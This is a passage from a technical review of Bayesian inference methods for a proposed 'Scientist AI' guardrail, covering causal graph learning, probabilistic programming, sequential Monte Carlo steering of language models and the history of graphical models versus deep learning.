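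A Scientist AI would use the evidence mainly in this second way, to weigh hypotheses, so the criticism only partly applies, but sensitivity to the prior is still a concern. Widening the range of the unknown temperature a hundredfold barely changes a theory's predictions given the data, but it cuts the theory's odds a hundredfold. If that theory is the one that predicts harm, the guardrail's decision could depend on how someone set the range.

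### Counting causal graphs

The best-studied space of theories is the set of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. There are 3 possible DAGs for two variables, 25 for three, 29,281 for five, about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, and about 2 × 10⁷² for twenty, which is far too many to check one by one.

A graph's score is its prior times its evidence. In the usual models, the evidence is a product of one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable and its parents, or direct causes. Simple models have an exact formula for each factor, but others need an approximation. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) uses the Laplace approximation for gene networks in breast cancer.

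The product form lets an exact algorithm combine results for subsets of the variables instead of listing graphs. For n variables, it can find the probability of each possible arrow in about n × 3ⁿ steps, which is 70 billion steps for 20 variables and 5 × 10²⁰ for 40. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that exact methods are feasible only up to about 20 variables.

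Errors in the evidence matter here because the penalty for an unnecessary arrow is small. By a standard approximation, each extra parameter lowers the log evidence by half the logarithm of the number of observations, which is 3.5 nats for 1,000 observations. An error of 3 nats would cancel most of that penalty. With the same number of observations, leaving out a real arrow that improves each prediction by 0.05 nats lowers the log evidence by 50 nats. *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that avoiding overfitting is much harder than finding real structure.

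### Graphs that no observation can separate

Suppose rain wets the grass and wet grass wets the owner's shoes. The graph is rain → grass → shoes. Reversing both arrows gives a graph that fits equally well, and so does one in which wet grass causes both the rain and the wet shoes. All three imply only that, once the state of the grass is known, the shoes give no further information about rain. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains that no amount of observational data can separate theories that predict the same observations, but further assumptions or experiments can. For example, hosing the lawn wets the shoes but doesn't bring rain, which rules out the two graphs in which wet grass causes rain.

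A guardrail predicts the effects of actions, so it has to get the direction of each causal arrow right. When the data can't determine a direction, the result depends on the prior. In *SVI-DAG*, Zinage (2026) generated 1,000 observations in which one variable caused another through a linear relationship with Gaussian noise. The method gave the wrong direction a probability of 84.7% when the prior strongly favoured it, and gave the right direction 83.2% when the prior favoured that instead. A neutral prior left the two about equal, which is appropriate because the data can't distinguish them. Jain and colleagues suggest using a posterior over graphs to choose the next experiment, which could then determine the direction.

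### Random walks over graphs and orderings

The simplest MCMC method for graphs is a random walk that adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time. Most proposed changes make the graph much worse, so the walk rejects them and stays in place. On a network of 441 variables, it accepted only about one proposal in 6,000. Nikzad and colleagues wrote a sampler called Gibby that calculates how long the walk would stay in place and skips most of that time, which made it about 200 times faster on this network. Gibby also makes larger moves that redraw all the parents of a variable at once.

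Another approach samples orderings of the variables instead of graphs. Twenty variables have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, far fewer than their 2 × 10⁷² graphs. Within an ordering, each variable can only have parents that come before it, and its parents can be chosen independently of the other variables' parents. The sum over all the graphs that fit the ordering therefore splits into one smaller sum per variable. But some graphs fit more orderings than others. With three variables, the graph without arrows fits all six orderings and a chain fits only one, so treating all orderings as equally likely favours sparse graphs. A sampler called BiDAG avoids this bias by arranging the variables into ordered groups, so that each graph belongs to only one arrangement.

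Nikzad and colleagues compared the two samplers with DAG-GFlowNet, a GFlowNet that starts with an empty graph and adds one arrow at a time. Tristan Deleu, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2022. A 2023 extension samples the graph together with the parameters that describe how each variable depends on its parents, but Nikzad and colleagues used only the original version.

The test compared each method's arrow probabilities with exact or near-exact answers on four networks of 8 to 20 variables, and scored the method by its largest error. Gibby's error quickly approached the smallest possible for the number of samples. BiDAG did well on 8 variables but got stuck on the larger networks. The best runs of DAG-GFlowNet were accurate on 8 variables but not on 11, and the program froze on datasets with 17 or more. Nikzad and colleagues ran it with its default settings, so better tuning might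 help. Still, this is a poor result for the method closest to Bengio's 2025 proposal, and it contrasts with the near-perfect match on five variables described earlier.

No exact answer exists for the larger networks, with 56 and more than 220 variables, so Nikzad and colleagues checked whether five separate runs agreed. Gibby's runs gave very similar arrow probabilities, while BiDAG's runs often got stuck in different modes. Agreement is encouraging, but all five runs could miss the same mode.

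### Following gradients through a space of graphs

Other methods replace the discrete choice of arrows with continuous numbers, so that a computer can follow a gradient. DiBS, which Lars Lorch and colleagues introduced in 2021, moves a set of candidate graphs toward higher scores while pushing them away from each other. BayesDAG, from 2023, gives each variable a number that sets its place in an ordering. Arrows can run in only one direction along the ordering, so the graph can't contain a loop. BayesDAG combines MCMC with variational inference.

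Zinage compared both with a new variational method, SVI-DAG, and three others on simulated graphs of 25 and 50 variables. SVI-DAG had the most accurate arrow probabilities at most sample sizes. The methods also analysed a standard set of 7,466 real measurements of 11 molecules in human cells, for which biologists have an accepted graph with 18 arrows. The table includes ProDAG, another variational method:

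| Method | Average errors per sampled graph | Score for ranking arrows (0.5 is chance) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiBS | 40.7 | 0.66 | 6 |
| BayesDAG | 28.7 | 0.62 | 267 |
| SVI-DAG | 25.7 | 0.58 | 134 |
| ProDAG | 19.7 | 0.53 | 100 |

An error is an arrow that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to get the accepted graph. A graph with no arrows would have 18 errors, fewer than any of these methods averaged. Some errors are arrows whose direction the data may not determine. Allowing for this improves the scores somewhat, but the best ranking score only rises to 0.70.

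A method can also give good probabilities for single arrows but a poor posterior over whole graphs. In the example with rain, grass and shoes, suppose the three equivalent graphs are equally likely. The arrow from rain to grass appears in one graph and the arrow from shoes to grass in another, so each has a probability of 1/3. A method that treats arrows as independent would give the graph with both arrows a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, although the data rule it out.

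SVI-DAG uses a normalizing flow to represent such dependencies. Removing the flow barely changed the accuracy of the arrow probabilities. But on ten-variable graphs small enough for Zinage to list every graph equivalent to the true one, the full method gave some probability to only 6% of them on average, and the version without the flow gave probability to none. A Scientist AI with the same fault could be well calibrated on individual causal links and still miss most of the theories that fit the data.

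### A thousand variables in under a second

Amortized methods, which train a network on simulated graphs and datasets, have handled much larger graphs. Lorch and colleagues introduced an early example, AVICI, in 2022. In *CauScale*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on graphs of up to 500 variables, a size at which AVICI ran out of memory. They scored it by average precision, which is 100% if the network ranks every real arrow above every false one.

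CauScale scored 99.6% on simulated graphs of 100 variables with linear relationships, and 96.6% on graphs of 1,000. It took 0.83 seconds for each of the larger graphs, compared with 3.3 seconds for AVICI and about three hours for NOTEARS, a popular method that optimizes each graph separately. On 100-variable graphs with polynomial relationships, which it was not trained on, CauScale's score fell to 50.3%. It scored 54% on simulated data for 100 genes and 39% for 200.

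Most of CauScale's training data came from simulated experiments that changed one variable at a time, which makes the direction of an arrow much easier to find. CauScale predicts each pair of variables separately, so it outputs link probabilities rather than a posterior over whole graphs. On the 1,000-variable graphs with polynomial relationships, Peng and colleagues had to remove an average of 103 arrows to eliminate loops.

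*Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to predict which variables are linked and, separately, an order for the variables, which together define one graph without loops. *DAG-FM* (2026) describes a network that approximates the posterior and can either sample graphs or return the most probable one. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) amortizes only the likelihood and leaves the search to an established method. This preserves that method's theoretical guarantees, whereas the theory of fully amortized methods is still poorly understood.

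Simulated benchmarks can also make a method look better than it is. Alexander Reisach and colleagues warned in 2021 that the scale of the simulated variables often reveals their causal order. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, and each effect equals its cause plus noise with a variance of 1. If A also has a variance of 1, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the order. Reisach and colleagues found that a simple method based on this sorting could match leading algorithms, and that those algorithms did much worse once every variable had the same variance. In real data, the variance depends on the choice of units, such as metres or millimetres, so sorting by variance isn't a reliable way to find the causal order. Peng and colleagues leave tests on real observational data for future work.

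### Small pieces of a large world

Even 1,000 statements allow more than 10^150,000 graphs, and a Scientist AI would have to handle far more statements. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues avoids sampling whole graphs because the Explainer picks only a few statements for each query.

This greatly reduces the computation. The exact algorithm takes about 590,000 steps for a piece with ten statements. *DCD-PFN* (2026) uses a related idea for ordinary datasets. It first learns the Markov blanket of one target variable, which consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable improves the prediction of the target.

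However, choosing the wrong piece can produce a wrong answer. Suppose the Explainer selects only "my lawn is wet" and "the neighbour's lawn is wet". These tend to be true together, so the system might conclude that watering one lawn wets the other. Including rain would correct the mistake. Stith and colleagues point out that the usual assumption, that no such common cause is missing, can't be tested in practice. Missing a few causes may be tolerable. When Peng and colleagues hid up to eight of the most influential variables in a 100-variable graph, CauScale still scored above 97% on straight-line relationships, but its score fell substantially when they hid 64.

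Each method above learns from a table with hundreds or thousands of rows, each giving a value for every variable, but many statements in ordinary text concern a single event, such as one day's rain. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio proposes expressing hidden causes in natural language, so that the system can answer questions about causes nobody has observed directly. A network that can interpret language could also treat rain on different days as similar events and learn from them together. But a trained network would then supply the scores that the simplest graph models calculate with a formula, and its errors would add to the computational uncertainty.

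LawZero could test the Explainer on simulated graphs of up to about 20 variables, where the exact answers are available. The Explainer would select a few variables for each question, and the researchers would compare the resulting probability with the one from the whole graph. The questions should cover the effects of interventions, because variables that are enough to predict whether a lawn is wet may not be enough to predict what happens when someone waters it.

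## Theories as programs, and language models that propose them

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but many theories also involve counting, repetition or memory. A computer program can directly express a theory like "the sprinkler runs every third day unless it has already rained twice that week". Some researchers therefore favour a fourth approach to Bayesian prediction: write each theory as a program, calculate its probability explicitly, and use neural networks only to make the search for theories feasible.

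Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the world model behind a guardrail has to be ordinary symbolic code, because engineers can prove general statements about code but not about billions of network weights. Worden compares a neural network to a multiplier that looks up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, those 120 entries are right, but any other entry could be wrong. A short program that computes each product gives engineers a reason to trust answers they haven't tested.

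### Programs that make random choices

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two extra instructions. One draws a random value, and the other states what someone observed. The wet lawn takes four lines:

```
rain      = yes with probability 0.2, otherwise no
sprinkler = yes with probability 0.1, otherwise no
wet       = rain or sprinkler
observe that wet is yes
```

The programmer describes only how the lawn gets wet, and separate software, called an inference engine, works out the posterior. The simplest engine runs the program many times and keeps only the runs that match the observation, which are about 28% of the runs here. The same engine can work on an unrelated program. In an example from *Attention for Inference Compilation* (2019), the program describes an electrical circuit, and the engine uses a measured current to infer the voltage and whether a resistor is faulty.

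Le, Baydin and Wood (2016) distinguish two kinds of probabilistic programming system in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*. BUGS and Stan allow efficient inference but accept only a restricted range of models. Church, Venture and Anglican are "universal", meaning they can express any computation. One random choice in a universal program can determine how many others follow. For example, a program might draw the number of sprinklers on a street and then draw whether each one ran, so its unknowns cannot all be listed in advance. Among newer systems, Pyro builds on the deep-learning library PyTorch and offers gradient-based inference, while Gen lets users program parts of the inference themselves.

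No engine works well on every program. A program can encode the 300-guest puzzle described earlier, so an engine that was quick and accurate on all programs would solve every problem in NP. In practice, engines that follow gradients also need derivatives, which most scientific simulators don't provide. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) notes that better algorithms for graphical models carry over almost directly to the simpler probabilistic languages, but less well to the more general ones.

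Better engineering helps up to a point. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) wrote *Swift*, a compiler that removes much of an engine's bookkeeping, and it ran 12 to 326 times faster than other engines on a variety of problems. But if each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the work, even a 326-fold speedup allows only about eight more causes in the same time.

### Training a network for one program

Le and colleagues reduce the computation by amortizing inference for each program separately, a method they call inference compilation. As in neural posterior estimation, they train a network on simulated runs to predict the program's random choices from the data. Because runs can differ in length, they add a new component to the network whenever a run reaches a random choice that no earlier run reached.

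When real data arrive, the program runs again, but the network now suggests a value for each random choice. An importance weight corrects for the suggestions. On the wet lawn, suppose the network suggests rain 70% of the time. If it suggests no rain, it then suggests the sprinkler 95% of the time, and otherwise it leaves the sprinkler at its prior of 0.1. The weights are:

- rain: 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286
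- no rain, sprinkler on: (0.8 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.95) = 0.281
- no rain, sprinkler off: 0, because the grass would be dry

Both useful weights are close to the evidence of 0.28, so almost every run counts about equally. Only 1.5% of the runs are wasted, compared with 72% for the simplest engine. Le and colleagues reported significant speedups in finding clusters in data and reading Captchas, the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots.

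Baydin, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Etalumis*, applied the idea to Sherpa, a particle-physics simulator with nearly a million lines of code. Rewriting Sherpa in a probabilistic language was impractical, so they intercepted its requests for random numbers. Their software could then choose each number and steer the simulator toward runs that match a detector reading. They used this to study how a particle called the tau lepton decays. The calculation had about 25,000 unknowns, and they described it as the largest posterior inference yet in a universal language.

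They used two engines, MCMC and a compiled network. With MCMC, they had to discard roughly the first million runs of Sherpa before the samples were usable, but the results gave them a trustworthy reference. The compiled network is much faster and can handle new readings without starting again, but it was trained on 1,024 machines with 32,768 processor cores in total. As with DINGO, physicists had already written the simulator, whereas a Scientist AI would usually have to find the program too.

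### Finding the program

Bayes' rule can score programs in the same way as other theories. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, the score is

2^(−length in bits) × P(data | program)

The second factor comes from running the program. Suppose a series of coin flips alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. Suppose also that a program that flips a fair coin is 10 bits long and one that alternates is 16. After n flips, the first scores 2^−(10 + n) and the second 2^−16. The scores are equal after six flips, and after 20 the alternating program is about 16,000 times as probable. Worden calls this comparison a "Bayesian balance", with the bits needed to state a theory on one side and the bits of data it accounts for on the other.

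Finding a good program is slow, even though scoring one may be quick. There are 2⁴⁰ programs of 40 bits, and a computer that tests a billion a second would need 18 minutes to try them all. It would need 37 years for 60-bit programs and 38 million years for 80-bit programs. *Learning Probabilistic Programs* (2014) used MCMC to search over program text, with encouraging results. But a small change to a working program often breaks it, which makes it hard for a random walk to get from one good program to another.

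Two well-known systems made the search easier by giving it better building blocks. In 2015, Brenden Lake and colleagues represented handwritten characters as programs for drawing them with pen strokes. Their system could learn a new character from a single example, but the researchers had designed the general form of the programs. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, built its own library. It turned code that several solutions shared into new commands, and it trained a network to suggest which commands a new problem needed. A larger library makes later programs shorter, and shortening a 60-bit program to 40 bits cuts the 37-year search to 18 minutes.

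### Language models that write the rules of a game

A language model trained on large amounts of human code can propose a whole program at once. WorldCoder (2024) uses one to write a single Python program that predicts what happens next in a game, and to repair the program when its predictions are wrong. This takes little data and works on simple grid games, but Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PoE-World* that searching for one large program is intractable even for Atari games.

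They split the task into hundreds of small programs, which they call experts. One might state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The system multiplies the experts' predictions together, after raising each to the power of its weight:

P(next state) ∝ P₁(next state)^w₁ × P₂(next state)^w₂ × …

Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that the player moves, while another, which applies next to walls, gives an 80% chance that the player stays put. If their weights are 1 and 2, moving scores 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 and staying scores 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, so the combined prediction is a 64% chance of staying. An expert that makes no prediction about a feature of the game treats every value as equally likely, so it doesn't affect the combined prediction for that feature. The system fits the weights to recorded play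 and deletes experts with very low weights, so it can drop a bad rule without rewriting the others.

The system started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play. It then practised for up to 3,000 steps, using its learned rules to plan ahead. The table compares it with WorldCoder, which had the same data, and with the reinforcement-learning method PPO. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* a positive score means the player collected a key.

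| Method | Practice steps | Pong | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | up to 3,000 | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | up to 3,000 | −12.3 | 100 |

PoE-World was the only method to get the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although the player in its demonstration never scored. It also got the key in a rearranged version of the game for which it had no demonstration. Its model of the original game had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and let the player fly. On randomly chosen frames, PoE-World predicted the next state of the game exactly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. But it lost heavily in Pong, where PPO did far better with enough practice.

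These results show that a language model can find useful theories from very little data. But PoE-World fits a single set of weights by maximum likelihood instead of calculating a posterior over theories, so it ends up with one blended set of rules rather than several rival ones. If the demonstration left it unclear whether skulls are deadly, a Scientist AI should keep a separate world model for each possibility, but PoE-World wouldn't. It also receives a list of objects instead of raw pixels, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust the object detector by hand for each game.

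### Extend, weight, resample

When the unknown is a piece of text, such as an explanation, a language model can serve as the proposal distribution. Drawing complete texts and weighting them at the end wastes computation, because many go wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead grows a set of partial texts, called particles. It repeatedly extends each particle, weights it by how promising it looks, and resamples, which copies the particles with high weights and drops many of the others.

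*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for this with the prompt "The Fed says" and a rule against words of more than five letters. The usual shortcut blocks any token that would immediately break the rule. It lets the model write "infl", the start of "inflation", after which the model has no natural way to continue.

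To see how SMC avoids this, suppose the model starts with "infl" 80% of the time and "debt" 20% of the time. After "infl", only 1% of the model's probability is on tokens that obey the rule, compared with 90% after "debt". With ten particles, one step looks like this:

| Start | Particles after extending | Weight of each | Expected particles after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| infl | 8 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
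| debt | 2 | 0.90 | 9.6 |

The exact probability that the output started with "infl", given that the next token satisfies the rule, is 0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 4%. Resampling matches this on average, whereas the shortcut would keep "infl" 80% of the time. The average weight, 0.188, also estimates the evidence, which here is the probability that the model's unconstrained output would satisfy the rule.

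Lew and colleagues applied SMC to Meta's LLaMA models using about as much computation as beam search, which keeps several partial texts and looks for the most probable complete one. The most probable text can be a poor answer. For the Fed prompt without a length rule, a wide beam search returned "no" because every longer continuation was individually less likely. The 7-billion-parameter model would write "no" only about once in 125,000 attempts, so a sampler would rarely choose it.

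### Looking ahead

SMC needs an early sign of which particles will turn out well. If a condition applies only to the finished text, such as whether a story is toxic, the partial texts may all look equally good. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network to estimate from a partial text how well the finished one is likely to score. These estimates, called twist functions, can set the weights and guide the choice of each token.

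They tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, to sample the rare stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Drawing stories at random and keeping only the toxic ones could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. When twist functions guided the choice of each token, SMC produced nearly exact samples with orders of magnitude fewer particles than it needed when the original model proposed the tokens. Once the proposal was this good, resampling made little difference.

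A harder task was to write 15 tokens that fit a given 10-token ending. The contrastive method that Zhao and colleagues introduced left a KL(P ‖ Q) of 8.9 nats, and the best method they tested left 4.9. By the e^KL rule, those proposals would need roughly 7,000 and 130 samples for just 15 tokens, and many explanations are much longer.

Zhao and colleagues also developed a check that can reveal missing modes. The usual SMC estimate gives a lower bound on the log evidence. With an exact sample from the target, they can also calculate an upper bound, and a small average difference between the two means the sampler is close to the target. LawZero could get exact samples from simulated cases, because each case comes with the explanation that produced it. But if the sampler misses an explanation with a 1% posterior probability, only about one simulated case in 100 would directly reveal the omission.

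### Checking code and mathematics as the model writes

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, used ordinary software to supply the weights. For database queries in the language SQL, a grammar rules out invalid tokens, and a slower program checks that each column belongs to the right table. For data-science code, the system runs the unfinished program to see whether it crashes. The scores below are accuracies, except for the molecules, where 1 is the best possible drug-likeness:

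| Task | Llama model size | Model alone | SMC with 10 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planner's goal in formal language | 8 billion | 0.063 | 0.419 |
| Designing drug-like molecules | 8 billion | 0.132 | 0.577 |
| Writing data-science code | 70 billion | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Writing database queries | 8 billion | 0.531 | 0.620 |

On three of the four tasks, SMC enabled a small model to beat one more than eight times larger. Much of the gain came from the checks themselves, since applying them only to finished answers raised the score to 0.289 on the planning task and 0.392 on molecules. Methods that came closer to the intended posterior generally scored better, which is some evidence that accurate inference is useful in itself. The particles' weights correlated with answer quality at about 0.8 on three tasks, but only 0.37 on data-science code. This is encouraging, though ranking answers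 well doesn't show that the weights are calibrated.

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, applied SMC to competition mathematics. Each particle is a partial solution, and a separate 7-billion-parameter network scores it after every step. With a budget of 64 solutions per problem, the percentages of correct answers on the 500-problem test MATH500 were:

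| Model | One answer | Best of 64 | Tree search | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The last result matched the score of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Puri and colleagues report that SMC needed between a quarter and a sixteenth as many solutions as the tree search to reach the same accuracy. They attribute this to imperfect scores. A search commits to the highest-scoring steps and can favor steps that the scorer has mistakenly rated highly, whereas resampling usually keeps some lower-scoring alternatives.

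However, the scoring network only approximates a likelihood. Multiplying the scores of the steps would match the Bayesian formula most directly, but a single score for the whole partial solution worked better. The method is therefore good at finding correct answers, but its particles don't necessarily follow a meaningful posterior.

### Programs as teachers

Running many particles for every question takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) move most of that computation into training in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their method, Program-based Posterior Training, starts with a language model inventing a scenario, such as a sports contest with a few known results, and some questions about it. The model then translates the scenario into a Pyro program. An inference engine computes the posterior for each question,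 and a smaller language model learns to reproduce each posterior as probabilities for the numbers from 0 to 100.

The earlier flight-recommendation experiments needed a hand-built Bayesian teacher. Here a language model writes a new teacher for each scenario, which partly removes that limitation. Zhang and colleagues generated 14,912 scenarios with 59,633 questions on sports, healthcare and general topics, and used more than 10,000 of the scenarios to fine-tune Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2 (7 billion).

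After training, the models' answers were much closer to the programs' answers, even on scenarios with a pattern of evidence that was absent from the training set. Training only on sports also improved the answers on healthcare. On sports questions, Llama's agreement with human judgments rose from an R² of 0.51 to 0.78, about the same as for programs written specifically for those questions. (An R² of 1 is perfect agreement.)

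Calibration also improved on ordinary multiple-choice tests that had nothing to do with the scenarios. The table gives Llama's calibration error in percentage points, with and without temperature scaling, the single-number correction described earlier:

| Test | Original | Original, scaled | Program-trained | Program-trained, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.2 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
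| HellaSwag | 19.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 15.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Winogrande | 28.9 | 12.6 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

Temperature scaling alone gave most of the benefit, but combining it with program training worked best on four of the five tests. Training the model on each full posterior, rather than only its average, also reduced its error on MMLU from 21.6 points to 11.2.

The programs are the method's weak point. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much stronger model than Llama, but its answers were further from the programs' answers than Llama's were before any training. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models handle such questions badly, but it may also reflect arbitrary assumptions in the programs, since two reasonable programmers could give the same contest different priors. Zhang and colleagues compared some of their programs with published ones and found strong agreement,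 but they acknowledge that the method depends on each program capturing its scenario faithfully. Another limitation is that all the questions had numerical or multiple-choice answers.

### Missing theories and text without a likelihood

A theory that the language model never proposes gets no weight, as with any proposal distribution, and resampling can drop a theory that it did propose. If one of ten particles has half the average weight, each of the ten draws has a 5% chance of picking it, so resampling drops it about 60% of the time. That particle may have been the only one whose theory predicts that an action would cause harm. Using more particles reduces this risk, as does resampling only when the weights have become very uneven.

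Likelihoods are the harder problem for a general question-answering system. A computer can run a game's rules or a database query and compare the result with the facts, but it is much less clear how probable a newspaper article is under a theory about the economy. A language model can estimate that probability by reading the theory and then scoring the article token by token, but small errors add up. If the wording of one theory happens to make the article's style more likely by 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token article will favour that theory by 10 nats, or about 22,000 to one, even if the article's content doesn't support it.

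Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design reduces this problem because the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, not the probability of its wording. But it still has to learn these probabilities. If a theory can run as a program, its likelihood comes from outside the network, which allows the kind of independent check used for DINGO.

Worden's argument for symbolic code has a similar limit. A guardrail has to predict how people will react to an AI's actions, so Worden accepts that its world model must cover the social and mental world as well as the physical one. Nobody has written such a model as a program, and one assembled from thousands of machine-written rules might be as hard to understand as a neural network.

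The computation for each query also grows with the number of particles. Ten particles take about ten times as much generation as one answer, although they can run in parallel and share calculations for any text they have in common. Scoring can take even more computation than generation. In Puri and colleagues' experiment, the scoring network had about seven times as many parameters as the smallest model it guided, so it used about seven times as many operations per token. Loula and colleagues' checks were ordinary programs, so they rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. A Scientist AI could use its particles as the sampled explanations it would already average over, so the main extra computation would be scoring them during generation.

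## Whether explicit probabilistic models keep pace with end-to-end training

Until about 2012, the leading systems for speech, vision and text included graphical models, a family of explicit probabilistic models that includes Bayesian networks. Within about five years, neural networks had largely replaced graphical models in all three fields.

### How graphical models lost their lead

Speech recognizers relied on hidden Markov models. The hidden states were fragments of speech sounds, and a mixture of bell curves gave the probability of each 10-millisecond slice of audio in each state. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the bell curves with a deep network. Trained on 309 hours of recorded phone conversations, the new system got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for the older kind. The older kind needed about 2,000 hours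 of training data to reach 18.6%. Later recognizers dropped the hidden Markov model too.

The deformable part model was a leading method for detecting objects in images. It treated a bicycle, for example, as a frame and wheels whose positions were hidden variables. It scored 33.7% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard detection test. In work first released in 2013, Ross Girshick and colleagues reached 58.5% with a neural network, though it had also trained on a much larger set of labelled photographs.

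Translation systems used to rely on tables of phrases built with models of the hidden links between words in two languages. In 2014, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues narrowly beat such a system with neural networks that read and wrote whole sentences, scoring 34.8 to its 33.3 on the usual measure of translation quality. Two years later, Google reported that its neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than its phrase-based one.

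The probabilistic models lost partly because people had chosen their structure by hand. A standard hidden Markov model assumes that once the current state is known, neighbouring slices of sound give no further information about each other. This is false for real speech, and training on more data doesn't remove the assumption. A deep network could take in many neighbouring slices at once and learn how they were related.

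Another reason was that training often required inference at every step. In many graphical models of images, the gradient for each parameter is

average of its feature in the data − average of its feature under the model

The second average runs over every possible configuration. It can be computed efficiently for a chain, but a grid of 100 by 100 pixels has a treewidth of 100, which makes exact inference infeasible. Researchers had to approximate the average, and the errors affected every update. An end-to-end network gets its exact gradient from one forward pass and one backward pass.

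Those passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which graphics cards do very quickly, whereas many inference algorithms work through their variables in sequence. This explanation fits speech recognition less well. Deep networks became more accurate than the older bell-curve models while they were still harder to train on large clusters of machines, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2012 as the networks' main disadvantage. The engineering that removed this disadvantage came later.

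### Sutton's lesson and what survived

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into systems, which helped at first, but simpler methods based on search or learning overtook those systems as computation became cheaper. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

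In Sutton's account of 1970s speech recognition, hidden Markov models beat systems built on expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract, so his argument is not against probability as such. A Scientist AI would learn its explanations instead of having engineers draw the graph, and could use extra computation to search for better ones. Its main hand-built parts are the sorting of text into facts and claims, and the rules about what the Explainer must consider. But Sutton's argument concerns the long run, so it doesn't show that a method needing several times as much computation will be competitive in 2027.

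Latent-variable models, which explain data through hidden variables, also remained in use. The variational autoencoder, introduced in 2013, replaced slow inference with an encoder network. Diffusion models treat a series of increasingly noisy images as hidden variables and are trained with an objective derived from the evidence lower bound. On this reading, hand-built structure and slow inference failed to keep pace, and the Bayesian ideas did well once researchers removed both.

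However, diffusion models avoid the hardest part of inference. The developer decides in advance how noise turns a photograph into each hidden image, so the training software can produce any of them with one formula. A Scientist AI can't do this, because its hidden statements have fixed meanings, and nobody can decide in advance, for example, how likely it is that rain wet the lawn.

The record for text is also less encouraging. In 2015, Samuel Bowman and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sentences and found that the network tended not to use its hidden variables, because it could predict each word well enough from the previous ones. Plain next-word prediction later became the dominant approach. TabPFN shows that training toward a Bayesian target can produce a leading system, but its training relied on a simulator.

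### What reinforcement learning adds

Current frontier models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and then gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Comparing models with similar pretraining losses therefore gives a rough idea of what reinforcement learning adds.

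OpenAI published such losses in November 2026, measured on its own code. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets them beside scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

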